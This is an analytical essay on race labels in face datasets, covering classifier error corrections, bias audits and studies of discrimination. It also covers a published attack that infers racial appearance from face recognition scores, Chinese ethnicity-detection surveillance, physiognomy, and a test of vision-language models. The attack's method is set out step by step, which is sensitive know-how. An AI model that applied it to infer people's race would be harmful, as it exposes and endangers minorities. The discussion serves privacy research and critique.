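The margins cover only sampling error, not labelling mistakes. If the workers had labelled 1% of the other faces Black by mistake, about ten of the roughly 40 "Black" faces in the sample would be wrong. The shares add up to 100% without the "Cannot Determine" answer that workers could choose, so either no worker chose it or the paper left those faces out.

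There is much less evidence for CelebA-HQ. In *Disentangling Racial Phenotypes*, Yucer, Atapour Abarghouei and colleagues (2024) cite an earlier paper for the claim that more than 70% of the people in the dataset are White and fewer than 10% are African. To make the dataset more diverse, they used a program to give its faces African features and then removed poor images by hand. Their edition has 17,861 original pictures and 8,652 altered ones. Anyone who reports the make-up of CelebA-HQ should therefore say which edition they used.

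The skin labels that Sattigeri and colleagues added to CelebA by hand offer a rough guide to its racial makeup. Their first classifier for "Attractive" made errors on 18.46% of the dark-skinned images, 19.73% of the light-skinned ones and 19.45% of all images. These rates imply that about 22% of the test images had the dark label. The same calculation for two other classifiers in the paper gives about 15%, so one of the published figures may be slightly wrong. Even 15% would be a poor estimate of the Black share, because "dark" started at medium brown and would have included many Latino and South Asian celebrities.

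### Correcting a dataset's shares

Suppose a researcher runs a classifier on all 70,000 FFHQ images to check what share of the faces are Black. Assume that the true share is 4%, and that the classifier has a sensitivity of 0.90 (the share of Black faces it labels Black) and a specificity of 0.98 (the share of all other faces it does not label Black).

| Reference label | Classifier: Black | Classifier: not Black | Total |
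|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2,520 | 280 | 2,800 |
| Not Black | 1,344 | 65,856 | 67,200 |
| Total | 3,864 | 66,136 | 70,000 |

The classifier labels 3,864 faces as Black, which is 5.5% of the total instead of the actual 4%. Only 2,520 of these labels, or 65%, are correct. Its overall accuracy is still 97.7%, because nearly all the faces are in the larger group. The 2% error rate for that group produces almost five times as many mistakes as the 10% error rate for Black faces, because it applies to 67,200 faces.

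If t is the true share, the classifier will report

r = t × sensitivity + (1 − t) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for t gives the correction:

t = (r + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In this case, t = (0.0552 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0352 / 0.88 = 0.04. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

The correction depends most on specificity. If the true specificity is 0.98 but the researcher assumes 0.97, the corrected share falls to 2.9%, while assuming 0.99 raises it to 5.1%. Errors in sensitivity matter less. Assuming 0.80 when the true value is 0.90 gives 4.5%. A published accuracy figure therefore can't replace hand-labelling a random sample from the dataset itself.

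If both properties come from 1,000 hand-labelled faces, the corrected share has a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points. Counting the Black faces in that sample without the classifier would give a margin of 1.2 points, so running the classifier on the other 69,000 images adds very little precision to a single total. The classifier is more useful when a researcher needs a label for every image or wants to compare many sets of images.

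False positives can make a classifier overstate the share of a rare group. Maluleke and colleagues studied truncation, a setting that makes generated faces look more realistic but less varied. In pictures from a generator trained on FFHQ, strong truncation cut the share that crowd workers labelled Black from 4% to 0%. They then used a classifier to label 110,000 generated images at many truncation levels. A classifier with a specificity of 0.98 would report about 2% Black faces even for a set that contained none.

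With more than two categories, the researcher needs the whole confusion matrix. The share reported for category j is

rⱼ = Σᵢ tᵢ mᵢⱼ,

where tᵢ is the true share of category i and mᵢⱼ is the proportion of its faces that the classifier puts in category j. Seven categories give seven equations, which a computer can solve for the true shares. The answer becomes unstable if the classifier treats two groups almost alike. If it spreads Latino and Middle Eastern faces over the categories in nearly the same proportions, many different mixtures of the two groups would produce the same report.

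### Correcting an error gap

Wrong labels also shrink the gap that a bias audit measures, and the effect is larger when one group is rare. Take the failure rates used earlier, 10% for Black faces and 2% for all others, which give a true gap of 8 percentage points. An auditor who uses the classifier's labels for the 70,000 images will find a failure rate among the "Black" faces of

0.652 × 10% + 0.348 × 2% = 7.2%.

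Only 0.4% of the faces in the other group are really Black, so its failure rate stays at about 2.0%. The measured gap is 5.2 points, more than a third smaller than the real gap.

In general, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by

(share of "Black" labels that are right) − (share of "not Black" labels that are wrong).

Here the factor is 0.652 − 0.004 = 0.648, so dividing 5.2 by 0.648 recovers the 8 points. The same classifier would shrink the gap far less on a balanced dataset. If half the faces were Black, the factor would be 0.89 and the measured gap about 7.1 points. An auditor therefore can't take a correction factor from a balanced benchmark and apply it to FFHQ.

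The correction assumes independence, meaning that within each true group the system is no more likely to fail on mislabelled faces than on the rest. Bad lighting alone can break that assumption. The next table keeps the true failure rates at 10% and 2% but changes which faces the system fails on.

| Which faces fail | Measured gap | Gap after "correction" |
|---|---|---|
| Failures are independent of labelling mistakes | 5.2 points | 8.0 points |
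| 12% of the other faces wrongly labelled Black fail | 8.9 points | 13.7 points |
| 40% of the Black faces that the classifier missed fail | 2.9 points | 4.4 points |

In the second case, the measured gap is too large, and the correction makes it much larger. In the third, the classifier labels many of the Black people the system fails on as members of the other group, and even the corrected gap is little more than half the real one.

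Hand-labelling the failures avoids this problem. In all three cases the system fails on only 1,624 of the 70,000 images, few enough for annotators to label every one. The auditor can then divide the number of failures on Black faces by the total number of Black faces, estimated from a random hand-labelled sample. The result still depends on the annotators, but not on whether the classifier and the face recognition system make errors on the same photographs.

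### What wrong labels do to studies of discrimination

Economists who study discrimination face the same problem when they have data on people's earnings or treatment but not their race. The effects they look for are often small enough for labelling errors to matter. Passengers on BlaBlaCar, a French ride-sharing site, see a driver's name and photograph before they book. Lambin and Palikot (2026), in *Fighting discrimination with reputation*, found that new ethnic minority drivers there earned 11.6% less than similar drivers from the majority.

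Suppose another researcher studied the same market with a face classifier that had a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. If 15% of the drivers belonged to a minority and the classifier's errors were independent of earnings, the measured gap would be about 8.6%.

It is doubtful here too that the classifier's errors are independent of earnings. A driver whom the classifier mistakes for a member of the majority may also look that way to passengers, and so face less discrimination. These drivers would then earn nearly as much as the majority, and the measured gap would shrink by less than the formula predicts. For a study of how passengers react to appearance, some of the labels counted as errors may be the right ones.

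*Racial bias, colorism, and overcorrection* provides an example from real data, because it labelled the same people twice. In 2007, newspapers reported research suggesting that referees in the NBA, the American men's basketball league, called more fouls on players of a different race. The paper examines whether referees in the women's league, the WNBA, then overcorrected by calling fewer fouls on such players. It labelled 505 players and 69 referees as Black or not Black, first with FairFace and then with two human raters, and a third rater settled disagreements.

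FairFace and the raters agreed 94.8% of the time. Both counted 335 Black players, but the two groups differ slightly in average skin tone, so they can't be exactly the same people. FairFace labelled 23 of the referees Black, while the raters labelled 27. Each referee works about 20 games a season in a crew of three, so even one changed label affects many games.

The paper then estimates how a Black player's fouls per 40 minutes, relative to those of other players, change when the crew goes from all Black to all non-Black. For 2007 to 2010, the estimate is 0.258 fewer fouls with the raters' labels (p-value 0.046) and 0.183 fewer with FairFace's labels (p-value 0.205). Economists usually treat a p-value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect, and only the estimate with the raters' labels meets that threshold.

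Random mislabelling by FairFace would shrink the estimate in this way. But both estimates are too imprecise to show that they differ, and the raters may have made some of the mistakes. The paper reports both sets of results, which show that this part of its case for overcorrection depends on whether FairFace or the raters labelled the photographs.

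## Judging an attack that infers racial appearance from a face recognition model

Labelling mistakes can also distort a test of privacy. *Class Attribute Inference Attacks* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2023) showed that an outsider could infer the racial appearance of people whom a face recognition model had learned to recognise, without having a photograph of any of them. The study scored the attack against labels from the FairFace classifier, which can itself be wrong. The attack matched those labels for 84% of the people, compared with 25% for random guessing.

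### How the attack works

The model under attack recognises a fixed list of people. Given a photograph, it returns a score for each person on the list, and a high score means the photograph resembles that person. The attacker can submit any picture and read every score, but can't look inside the model and has no names or photographs of the people on the list.

The attacker uses an image generator to make four versions of a stranger's photograph, in which the stranger looks Asian, Black, Indian or White but otherwise changes as little as possible. None of the versions needs to look much like the target, who is one of the people on the list. But if the target is Black, the Black version should usually get a higher score for the target than the other three.

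The attack uses many strangers because an edit can change more than the attacker intended. Turning someone's hair grey, for instance, can also make the face look older. For each stranger, the label of the highest-scoring version gets points equal to that version's lead over the runner-up, and the other labels get none. The attack then adds up the points across all the strangers and picks the label with the highest total. The table shows invented scores for one target.

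| Stranger | Asian version | Black version | Indian version | White version | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 3.9 | Black 0.8 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 2.8 | Indian 0.1 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 3.1 | Black 0.5 |

The Black label totals 1.3 points and the Indian label 0.1, so the attack infers Black. Narrow wins, like the one for the second stranger, have little effect on the result.

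In this form, the attack works only if the system outputs its scores. A door lock that only opens or stays shut would reveal much less.

### The results

Struppek and colleagues trained their models on CelebA celebrities, 100 for each of the four racial labels. These 400 people appeared in 11,265 photographs, about 28 each. The researchers trained the models only to identify each celebrity and did not give them the racial labels. A typical model identified the right celebrity in 83% of the photographs held back for testing.

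The strangers came from FFHQ or CelebA-HQ, and the choice made little difference. FFHQ is the more convincing source because CelebA-HQ consists of processed CelebA photographs. Some of its "strangers" could have been celebrities the model was trained on, unless the researchers removed them.

The 84% is an average over three models and three sets of attack images. The attack did better on gender and eyeglasses, at about 94% each, but random guessing would be right 50% of the time on those. On hair colour, which like race had four possible answers, it reached about 82%. Its mistakes on race included inferring White for some people whose reference label was Asian.

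All nine combinations of models and attack images involved the same 400 celebrities, so averaging their results doesn't show how well the attack would work on other people. If the 400 were a random sample, the 84% would have a margin of error of about 3.6 percentage points. For a single label, with 100 people, it would be about seven points.

Struppek and colleagues also found that models leaked more about people's gender after adversarial training, in which a model is trained on images with tiny changes designed to cause errors. On FaceScrub, a dataset of 530 people, the attack's accuracy on gender rose from 93.08% to 96.62%, or about 19 more people, although the models had become worse at recognising faces. The researchers think adversarial training makes a model rely more on visible features, such as hair and eyes, and less on faint patterns in the pixels. Many signs of racial appearance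 are also visible, so adversarial training may make models leak more about race too, but the paper has no experiment on this.

Later work supports a link between robustness and leakage, although it tested whether attackers could reconstruct recognisable faces, not whether they could infer race. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) found that a model's accuracy on manipulated images almost perfectly predicted how much it leaked, except when a defence worked by suppressing the signals that attackers follow. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, then showed that some of these exceptions were largely due to weak attacks. Against one such defence, a few simple changes to the attack raised the share of reconstructions that a classifier recognised as the right person from 10.5% to 69.2%.

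### Where the reference labels came from

Struppek and colleagues ran FairFace on every CelebA photograph to get reference labels. They removed photographs with inconsistent labels and, for each racial label, chose the 100 celebrities with the most photographs.

This favoured people whom FairFace labels consistently. Suppose a celebrity has 30 photographs, of which FairFace labels 17 White and 13 Indian. Removing the 13 leaves 17, too few for the White group, in which every celebrity had at least 31. The Indian group included people with as few as 19, either because CelebA contains fewer celebrities of Indian appearance or because FairFace labelled them less consistently.

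The categories also leave people out. FairFace's full list includes Latino and Middle Eastern, but the attack could assign only Asian, Black, Indian or White. If the researchers used the four-category version of FairFace, it would have given Latino and Middle Eastern celebrities one of those four labels, and the attack would have been counted as correct whenever it assigned the same label.

The researchers also used FairFace to check the attack images, and the attack used only sets in which FairFace gave every version the intended label. This could have tailored the attack to the features FairFace associates with each group. The effect was probably small, because the attack was about as accurate on race without the check.

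Relying on FairFace is a bigger problem for the paper's comparison with an older attack, which uses a model's internal workings to reconstruct a face for each person on the list. FairFace labelled the reconstructed faces, and the researchers compared those labels with the ones it had given the original photographs. The older attack did about as well on race as the new one, though less evenly across the groups. But a reconstruction would also have counted as a success if it reproduced whatever had caused FairFace to mislabel the original photograph.

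An attack's measured success can depend heavily on what is used to judge it. Smith and colleagues used two classifiers to identify the people in the same set of reconstructed faces. One recognised the right person in 43% of them, and the other, which was adversarially trained, in 90%. Nobody has published a similar comparison for the race attack, such as scoring it once with FairFace's labels and once with human annotators' labels.

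The 84% therefore measures how often the attack agrees with FairFace about celebrities whom FairFace labels consistently. It could be higher or lower than the share of people whose racial appearance the attack gets right.

### How wrong reference labels change the score

Struppek and colleagues suggest that their figures may understate the attack, partly because the datasets contain wrong labels. That is correct if the attack's mistakes are independent of the mistakes in the labels. Suppose the attack is right about 90% of people and the reference labels are also right about 90%. They agree when both are right and, occasionally, when both make the same mistake. With four labels and evenly spread errors, the attack's score is

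0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 1/3 = 81.3%.

An attack that is 90% accurate thus appears to be 81% accurate.

Shared mistakes instead raise the attack's measured accuracy. If FairFace labels a light-skinned Black actor White, the recognition model may respond to the same features. The attack is then likely to answer White too, and the scoring counts this as a success. In the table below, the reference labels are always wrong for 10% of people, and the attack is correct for 90% of the others.

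| What the attack does when the reference label is wrong | Score | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Errs independently | 81% | 90% |
| Repeats half the mistakes and gets the rest right | 86% | 86% |
| Repeats every mistake | 91% | 81% |

In general, if the reference labels are wrong for a share w of people, then

score = true accuracy + w × (s − a),

where s is the proportion of those people for whom the attack repeats the wrong label, and a is the proportion for whom it finds the right one. The difference s − a can be anything from −1 to 1. If FairFace mislabelled 10% of the celebrities, a score of 84% would be compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 74% to 94%.

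I expect shared mistakes to be more common than independent ones, because FairFace and the attacked model both process the same CelebA photographs. Removing the inconsistent labels may have made this worse, because it keeps the mistakes that FairFace makes in every picture of a person.

Struppek and colleagues write about "racial appearance" throughout, not about how the celebrities identify, so their wording fits the labels they used.

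### Why most "Black" inferences could be wrong

The test contained equal numbers of people with each label, but the people enrolled in a real system may be mostly from one group. Assume that the attack is right about 84% of the people in every group and spreads its errors evenly, so that 5.3% of each group receives each of the three wrong labels. If it targets 10,000 people, of whom 4% are Black (the share that crowd workers found in FFHQ), the results are:

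| | Attack infers Black | Attack infers another label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 336 | 64 | 400 |
| Not Black | 512 | 9,088 | 9,600 |
| Total | 848 | 9,152 | 10,000 |

Only 336 of the 848 "Black" inferences, or about 40%, are right. As with the classifier's labels for FFHQ, a small error rate in a much larger group produces many false inferences. The share of "Black" inferences that are right would be 64% if 10% of the people were Black, and 14% if 1% were.

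The attack would still classify 84% of the 10,000 people correctly. But if 69% of them were White, as in the crowd workers' labels for FFHQ, it would be only 15 percentage points more accurate than answering "White" every time. In the balanced test, it was 59 points more accurate than guessing.

The 40% figure also depends on the errors being evenly spread, which they weren't in the experiment. If the attack mislabels only 1% of non-Black people as Black, about 78% of its "Black" inferences would be right. A paper on such an attack should therefore publish its confusion matrix as numbers, so that readers can calculate the accuracy of these inferences for their own population.

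An inference that is correct only 40% of the time is still useful to an attacker, because it raises the chance that a particular person is Black from 4% to 40%. An attacker can also act only on the clearest results. A larger share of those inferences would probably be correct, but the attacker would miss some people.

### What the model adds to a guess

An attacker who learns someone's race from a model may have been able to guess it without the model. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, tested this with tables of personal data. Imputation means filling in a missing value using data about similar people, without access to the model under attack. For example, someone could guess a hospital patient's ethnicity from their age, diagnosis and bill.

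In one experiment, they trained a model on 50,000 Texas hospital records to predict which surgical procedure a patient had undergone. The attacker knew everything in a patient's record except ethnicity, and also had some complete records of other patients. From 10,000 candidates, the attacker picked the 100 who seemed most likely to be Hispanic. The table shows how many of those picks were right, depending on how many complete records the attacker had. About 28% of the patients were Hispanic, so random picks would be right about 28% of the time.

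| What the attacker uses | 5,000 records | 500 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation only | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Imputation and the model's outputs | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| Imputation and the model's internal workings | 64% | 51% | 50% |

Jayaraman and Evans found that the model gave an attacker with plenty of records no benefit they could distinguish from chance. The model helped attackers who knew little about the population, particularly those who could see the model's internals. Attackers who used the model's outputs without imputation did no better than picking at random.

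Average accuracy would have hidden much of this. In a similar test on US census records, always guessing the most common race was right 78% of the time, imputation 82%, and the best attack using the model's outputs 83%, only about one percentage point better than imputation. Jayaraman and Evans prefer to measure how often an attack is right when it claims that someone belongs to a minority, because people in a minority probably have more to lose from exposure.

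These results don't carry over directly to faces, because the hospital attacker had most of a patient's record and the face attacker has only a position on a list. Without that position, the best guess in the balanced test is right 25% of the time, and the face attack easily beats that.

To use the racial appearance of "person 217" against someone, an attacker has to find out who person 217 is, and will then usually have a name. A surname such as Nguyen or Kowalski is already strong evidence of racial appearance. For a celebrity, an image search would be quicker and more accurate than the attack. The people the attack could harm are private individuals, such as the residents enrolled in a building's entry system, and the experiments didn't include any.

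If the attack's errors are evenly spread, it infers "Black" for 84% of Black people and 5.3% of others. A result of "Black" would therefore multiply the odds that someone is Black, as estimated from their name, by about 16. This rough figure assumes that the attack's mistakes are unrelated to how misleading a person's name is.

| Chance that the person is Black, judging by the name | Chance after the attack infers "Black" |
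|---|---|
| 4% | 40% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 95% | 99.7% |

The attack therefore adds most when a person's name leaves their race unclear. A researcher could measure how much it adds by guessing the race of the same people from their names alone, then from their names and the attack together, and comparing the accuracy. Struppek and colleagues compared their attack only with random guessing and the older reconstruction attack.

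### Leaks about one person and about the training set

The hospital model mostly revealed patterns among patients in general, such as which combinations of age and diagnosis are common among Hispanic people. An attacker could use those patterns against patients whose records the model had never seen. Jayaraman and Evans tried removing the most exposed patients from the training data, about 39 on average, and retraining the model. They also tried differential privacy, which limits the influence of any one record on training. Neither helped much, because the patterns don't depend on any particular patient.

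The face attack infers the racial appearance of a specific person. The model has a score for that person only because it trained on their photographs, so this attack can't target anyone whose photographs were not in the training data.

A model can also reveal facts about its training data as a whole. *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (2025) defines property inference as an attempt to learn such facts, for example the proportion of the data that comes from a particular group. In the standard test, an attacker must decide which of two proportions is correct. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025) gives the example of inferring the ratio of men to women in the photographs used to train a race classifier. The attacker trains similar models on data with different known ratios and checks which model's outputs are most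 like those of the target model.

Domingo-Ferrer (2025) argues in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* that property inference is little threat to the people in the data. Learning that a face generator was trained mainly on images of White men may embarrass its maker, but it doesn't expose any particular man. Domingo-Ferrer also considers property inference useful for auditing models for bias. The exception is a model trained on data from one or a few people, such as the owner of a phone, because a fact about the data is then a fact about them.

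I think this exception is too narrow. If an attack shows that 95% of the residents enrolled in a building's entry system are Black, it also reveals a lot about each resident, even if there are 500 of them. Jayaraman and Evans similarly argue that a pattern learned from a model is a privacy risk if it lets someone make a more accurate guess about an individual. But an attacker who learns that 4% of a training set is Black learns almost nothing about any one person in it.

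An attack that is unreliable for individuals can still give accurate totals once its errors are corrected for. In the example of 10,000 people, the attack inferred "Black" for 848 people, more than twice the true number. An attacker who knows the error rates can recover the true share of 4% with the same correction used for a classifier's labels. The correction doesn't show which 336 of the 848 inferences are right.

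### Race labels in later attacks and defences

Many face recognition systems store enrolled people separately from the model, by turning each person's photograph into a list of numbers called a template. They later compare new photographs with these templates. *TEMPER* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026) studies what a thief could learn from stolen templates. Its simulated attackers trained classifiers on labelled templates of other people. When the templates were unprotected, the best attacker identified a person's group (African, Asian, Caucasian or Indian) with 90% accuracy, averaged over the four groups.

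The TEMPER defence transforms the templates to hide racial appearance. It reduced the best attacker's accuracy to 27.5% or less, close to the 25% expected by chance. However, it also reduced the share of matching pairs that the system recognised from 97.6% to 79.6%, at a setting where the system wrongly accepted one in 1,000 pairs of different people.

Öztürk and colleagues point out that if each person has one fixed label, a template that identifies the person perfectly must also determine the label. An attacker who can match a stolen template to a known person can look up that person's label. A defence can therefore hide race only from attackers who don't have a labelled template of the same person, and only by making recognition less accurate.

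The protection was also weaker when Öztürk and colleagues trained attackers on people from the same dataset as the targets. The two best-protected versions leaked 28.7% and 30.0%, and the attackers' accuracy against another version rose from 36.2% to 53.4%. A defence that passes a test with one set of labelled faces may therefore fail when the attacker has more suitable ones.

The researchers annotated the named public figures whose templates the attackers trained on, while the people they tested on had the labels supplied with RFW, one of the datasets in Khan and Fu's comparison. This is a better design than using one classifier throughout, because the attackers couldn't score well just by copying one labeller's habits. But Khan and Fu's classifiers agreed most on RFW, so its faces are probably easier to label than average. In another dataset, Öztürk and colleagues counted Hispanic and Middle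 Eastern people as Caucasian to fit RFW's groups, so an attack that worked well on White Europeans and poorly on Mexicans would look moderately successful on "Caucasians" there.

*Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025), which describes another attack on face recognition, used the FairFace classifier with four groups to check whether its generated faces had the intended racial appearance. The paper tested the classifier on FairFace's own validation photographs. This test measures how well the classifier reproduces FairFace's labels, but not how well it labels generated faces.

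*Robust Privacy* (2026) deals with a different leak, in which an attacker uses a model's answer to work out a hidden trait of the person whose data was just submitted. It proposes certified robustness as a defense, which guarantees that small changes to the input won't change the answer. If many inputs lead to the same answer, the answer reveals less about any one of them. Robustness may therefore protect the people whose data is submitted to a model while exposing more about the people whose data trained it.

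| Work | What it needs race labels for | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Struppek and colleagues | Scoring an attack on a recognition model | FairFace classifier |
| Öztürk and colleagues | Training attackers and testing a defence | The researchers' own annotation; RFW's labels |
| *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* | Checking generated faces | FairFace classifier |

None of these papers describes its labels as self-identified race. Better labels for a test with 400 celebrities would be inexpensive, since three annotators per person would make only 1,200 judgements, ideally from several photographs and without seeing the name. Many celebrities have also said in interviews how they identify. A researcher could score the attack against both sets of labels and report results separately for people on whom the annotators disagreed.

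## Weighing the harms of predicting race from faces

More accurate racial appearance labels would improve the tests described so far, but they would also make it easier to pick out people of one race in a crowd, and to exclude or follow them. Wrong predictions can misdescribe people or lead to bad decisions. Even when the label is right and nobody acts on it, classifying faces by race can do harm if it encourages people to treat race as a fact about the body or to judge character from a face.

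### Ethnicity detection in China

The clearest evidence of harmful use comes from China, where police have sought software that distinguishes the Han majority from Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim Turkic people from the north-western region of Xinjiang. *Treasury Identifies Eight Chinese Tech Firms* (US Treasury, 2021) cites estimates that the authorities in Xinjiang have detained 1 to 1.8 million Uyghurs and members of other minorities without proper legal grounds since 2017.

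Healy (2021), in *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China*, stresses that ethnicity detection, which sorts strangers, is not an extension of face recognition, which matches a face to a known person. To build a detector, a company needs thousands of hand-picked Uyghur faces, which probably take thousands of hours to prepare. Researchers have made such collections too. *Authorities using facial recognition tech track Uighur Muslims across China* (Hong Kong Free Press, 2019) reproduces a journalist's post about a database of Uyghur faces from a paper on recognising them.

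Healy works for IPVM, a US company that investigates the surveillance industry. The table combines Healy's evidence with IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020) and two news articles from The China Project, *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023) and *'Automated racism'*, which summarises a 2019 New York Times investigation.

| Stage | Evidence | Source |
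|---|---|---|
| Requested | Tenders for camera projects in Guangxi, Jiangsu and Gansu asked for software that could label faces as Uyghur | Healy |
| Tested | In January 2018, Huawei verified that Megvii's software could raise a "Uyghur alert" on Huawei equipment | IPVM |
| Offered | Developer guides from Dahua, Tiandy, Alibaba and Kingsoft listed Uyghur detection | Healy |
| Sold | A $6 million contract in Hainan in December 2022 specified Hikvision equipment with Uyghur detection | The China Project |
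| Used | A system in the city of Sanmenxia checked 500,000 times in one month whether residents were Uyghurs | The China Project |

The companies dispute parts of this. Huawei told IPVM that the 2018 report described "simply a test" with no real-world application, and Megvii said it did not design its products to target or label ethnic groups. The test report doesn't name any place where police used the alert, so it is not evidence of deployment. But Megvii's software passed the test, so the company must have already built the feature.

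Hikvision confirmed that it had once offered minority recognition and said a software update had removed it, according to Biometric Update's *Hikvision claims to have phased out minority recognition in biometric surveillance software*. The Hainan contract casts doubt on the removal because it included Uyghur detection in the product's "Standard Configuration". However, The China Project later corrected its article to note that the county did not award the contract directly to Hikvision. Whoever wrote the specification may also have copied an old product description.

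A Dahua document from December 2019 describes a system that gives police "real-time Uyghur warnings". Biometric Update's *Investigation reveals Dahua biometric systems sent ethnicity warnings to Chinese police* reports that the systems did send such warnings. Dahua's description is good evidence that the feature existed, but weaker evidence of how often police used it.

The Sanmenxia figure is the strongest evidence of large-scale use. The New York Times also found that almost two dozen police departments in 16 provinces and regions had sought the technology since 2018. But outsiders can rarely link a particular arrest to an ethnicity alert, because police don't publish the necessary records.

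Some of the software targets groups rather than individuals, whether or not anyone has done anything wrong. The US Treasury says that CloudWalk designed a system to alert the authorities if too many members of ethnic minorities gather in one place. Alibaba's guide described a service that could flag online pictures and videos containing Uyghur faces for review or removal.

The US government's accusations are weaker evidence than the companies' own manuals, because its press releases give few technical details and the US and China are rivals. The South China Morning Post's *US sanctions Chinese AI firm SenseTime, Xinjiang officials, citing human rights abuses* reports the US claim that a SenseTime subsidiary developed programs to determine ethnicity, with a focus on Uyghurs. SenseTime's *Company Statement* calls the accusations unfounded. But a SenseTime patent application that Healy found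 gives the example of searching for "a middle-aged Uyghur man with sunglasses and a beard".

A state can also single out minorities without predicting anything from their faces. ChinaFile's *'Because There Were Cameras, I Didn't Ask Any Questions'* (2020) describes Vera Zhou, a student who set off an alarm at a shopping mall checkpoint after scanning her identity card and looking into a camera. She had forgotten to pass as Han. Chinese identity cards state the holder's ethnicity, so police can look up the ethnicity of anyone they have identified. Ethnicity detection also lets them sort people they can't identify, such as passers-by whose faces match no record.

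Most of the public documents on ethnicity detection date from 2017 to 2022, so they don't show how common it is now. Biometric Update's *Dahua distances itself from Xinjiang biometric surveillance by cancelling contracts* reports that Dahua and Hikvision cancelled contracts in Xinjiang in December 2024. In *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"*, Tatlow and Feng (2026) describe a new study based on more than 300,000 procurement records and say that surveillance of minority regions is still important to the Communist Party.

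### When the prediction is wrong

A fairly accurate detector can still produce mostly false alarms. As an example with invented rates, suppose that one in 1,000 of the 500,000 checks in Sanmenxia was of a Uyghur, and that the software flagged 90% of Uyghurs and 1% of everyone else. It would then have produced 450 correct flags and 4,995 false ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
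| Uyghur | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Not Uyghur | 4,995 | 494,505 | 499,500 |
| Total | 5,445 | 494,555 | 500,000 |

Only about 8% of the flags would be right. Police might stop thousands of people who were flagged by mistake, and the 500 Uyghurs would still face a 90% chance of being flagged each time.

Greater accuracy reduces the harm from wrong predictions but increases the harm from correct ones, so better software would not make this system harmless. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of people who are not Uyghur, it would raise about 500 false alarms, and 47% of its flags would be correct. Fewer Han people would have trouble with the police, but the police would need much less time to find each Uyghur.

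Being misdescribed may itself be harmful. Campbell and Troyer found more psychological distress among self-identified American Indians whom interviewers had recorded as another race. These people probably never saw the interviewer's label, so if misclassification caused the distress, it was more likely because strangers had misread their race throughout their lives. An app that tells a Navajo user she is Latina might have the same effect, but a label in a researcher's private file is unlikely to.

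Wrong labels can also distort decisions about whole groups. In the earlier FFHQ example, a classifier's mistakes made a gap of 8 percentage points look like 5.2. A company that saw the smaller figure might decide the problem was not worth fixing. Multiracial people and American Indians would face more of this risk than most, since observers often see their race differently than they do.

### Physiognomy and the difference between race and character

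Stark and Hutson (2022), in *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence*, argue that computer vision is reviving physiognomy and the related practice of phrenology, which claimed to read character from the shape of the skull. They define "physiognomic AI" as using software to infer or rank a person's body composition, legally protected group, character, abilities or future from physical or behavioural characteristics. This definition covers programs that label race as well as those that claim to detect criminals.

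They think the problem is inherent in applying computer vision to people. A program has to reduce a person to measurable features, and its designers then attach a social category to certain patterns of those features. This makes the category look like a property of the body, which Benthall and Haynes also feared. *Facing Identity* (2024) applies this criticism to earlier work that claimed a computer could learn race from faces.

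Stark and Hutson also call many of these systems useless, and say they predict no better than random number generators or simple scoring by hand. That is a strong objection to predicting character, but it doesn't apply to racial appearance labels. A racial appearance label records how observers see a face, so the face must contain evidence for it, and classifiers reproduce annotators' labels far better than chance.

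Criminality has no such connection to appearance. In *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, Bowyer, King and colleagues accept that programs can predict race, age and gender from a photograph, but argue that any attempt to predict criminality is doomed to fail. They attribute the apparent successes to badly designed experiments. For example, if all the criminals' photographs come from one source and everyone else's from another, a program can score well by recognising the source.

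Race can produce a similar illusion. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people commit crimes equally often, but police watch the first group more closely, so courts convict 100 of its members and only 50 from the second. A program that labelled everyone in the first group "criminal" would flag 67% of the convicted people and 49% of the rest. It would beat chance without detecting anything about character. A program trained on conviction records could learn this rule from faces without receiving race labels.

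Stark and Hutson's stronger argument against racial labels is that the labels make race look natural. Careful wording helps, because "three annotators saw this person as Black" is a claim about the annotators. But a classifier outputs only "Black", and someone who uses it in a product may never read the paper that explains the label.

Companies also still sell tools that they say can read people's inner states. Zhang (2026) reports in *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* that firms at a police equipment expo in Beijing promoted cameras that they said could measure suspects' vital signs and "core motivation".

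### What vision-language models infer from a face

*FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) tested whether eight vision-language models, AI systems that can answer questions about pictures, would judge people from their faces alone. It asked the models 69 questions about hiring, law and healthcare for each of 1,505 cropped photographs from UTKFace, a dataset with race, gender and age labels.

Some of the multiple-choice questions supplied the relevant facts, such as a candidate's qualifications. Others asked about something a face can't reveal, such as whether the person is a doctor or a nurse, and the correct answer was "Cannot tell". The table shows how often each model answered the second type incorrectly.

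| Model | Unsupported answers | Largest difference between demographic groups (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5 | 5.4% | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.9% | 4.4 |
| InternVL3 | 7.8% | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 13.1% | 11.7 |
| CogVLM | 30.6% | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-VL | 31.9% | 8.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 82.2% | 9.3 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 99.0% | 0.7 |

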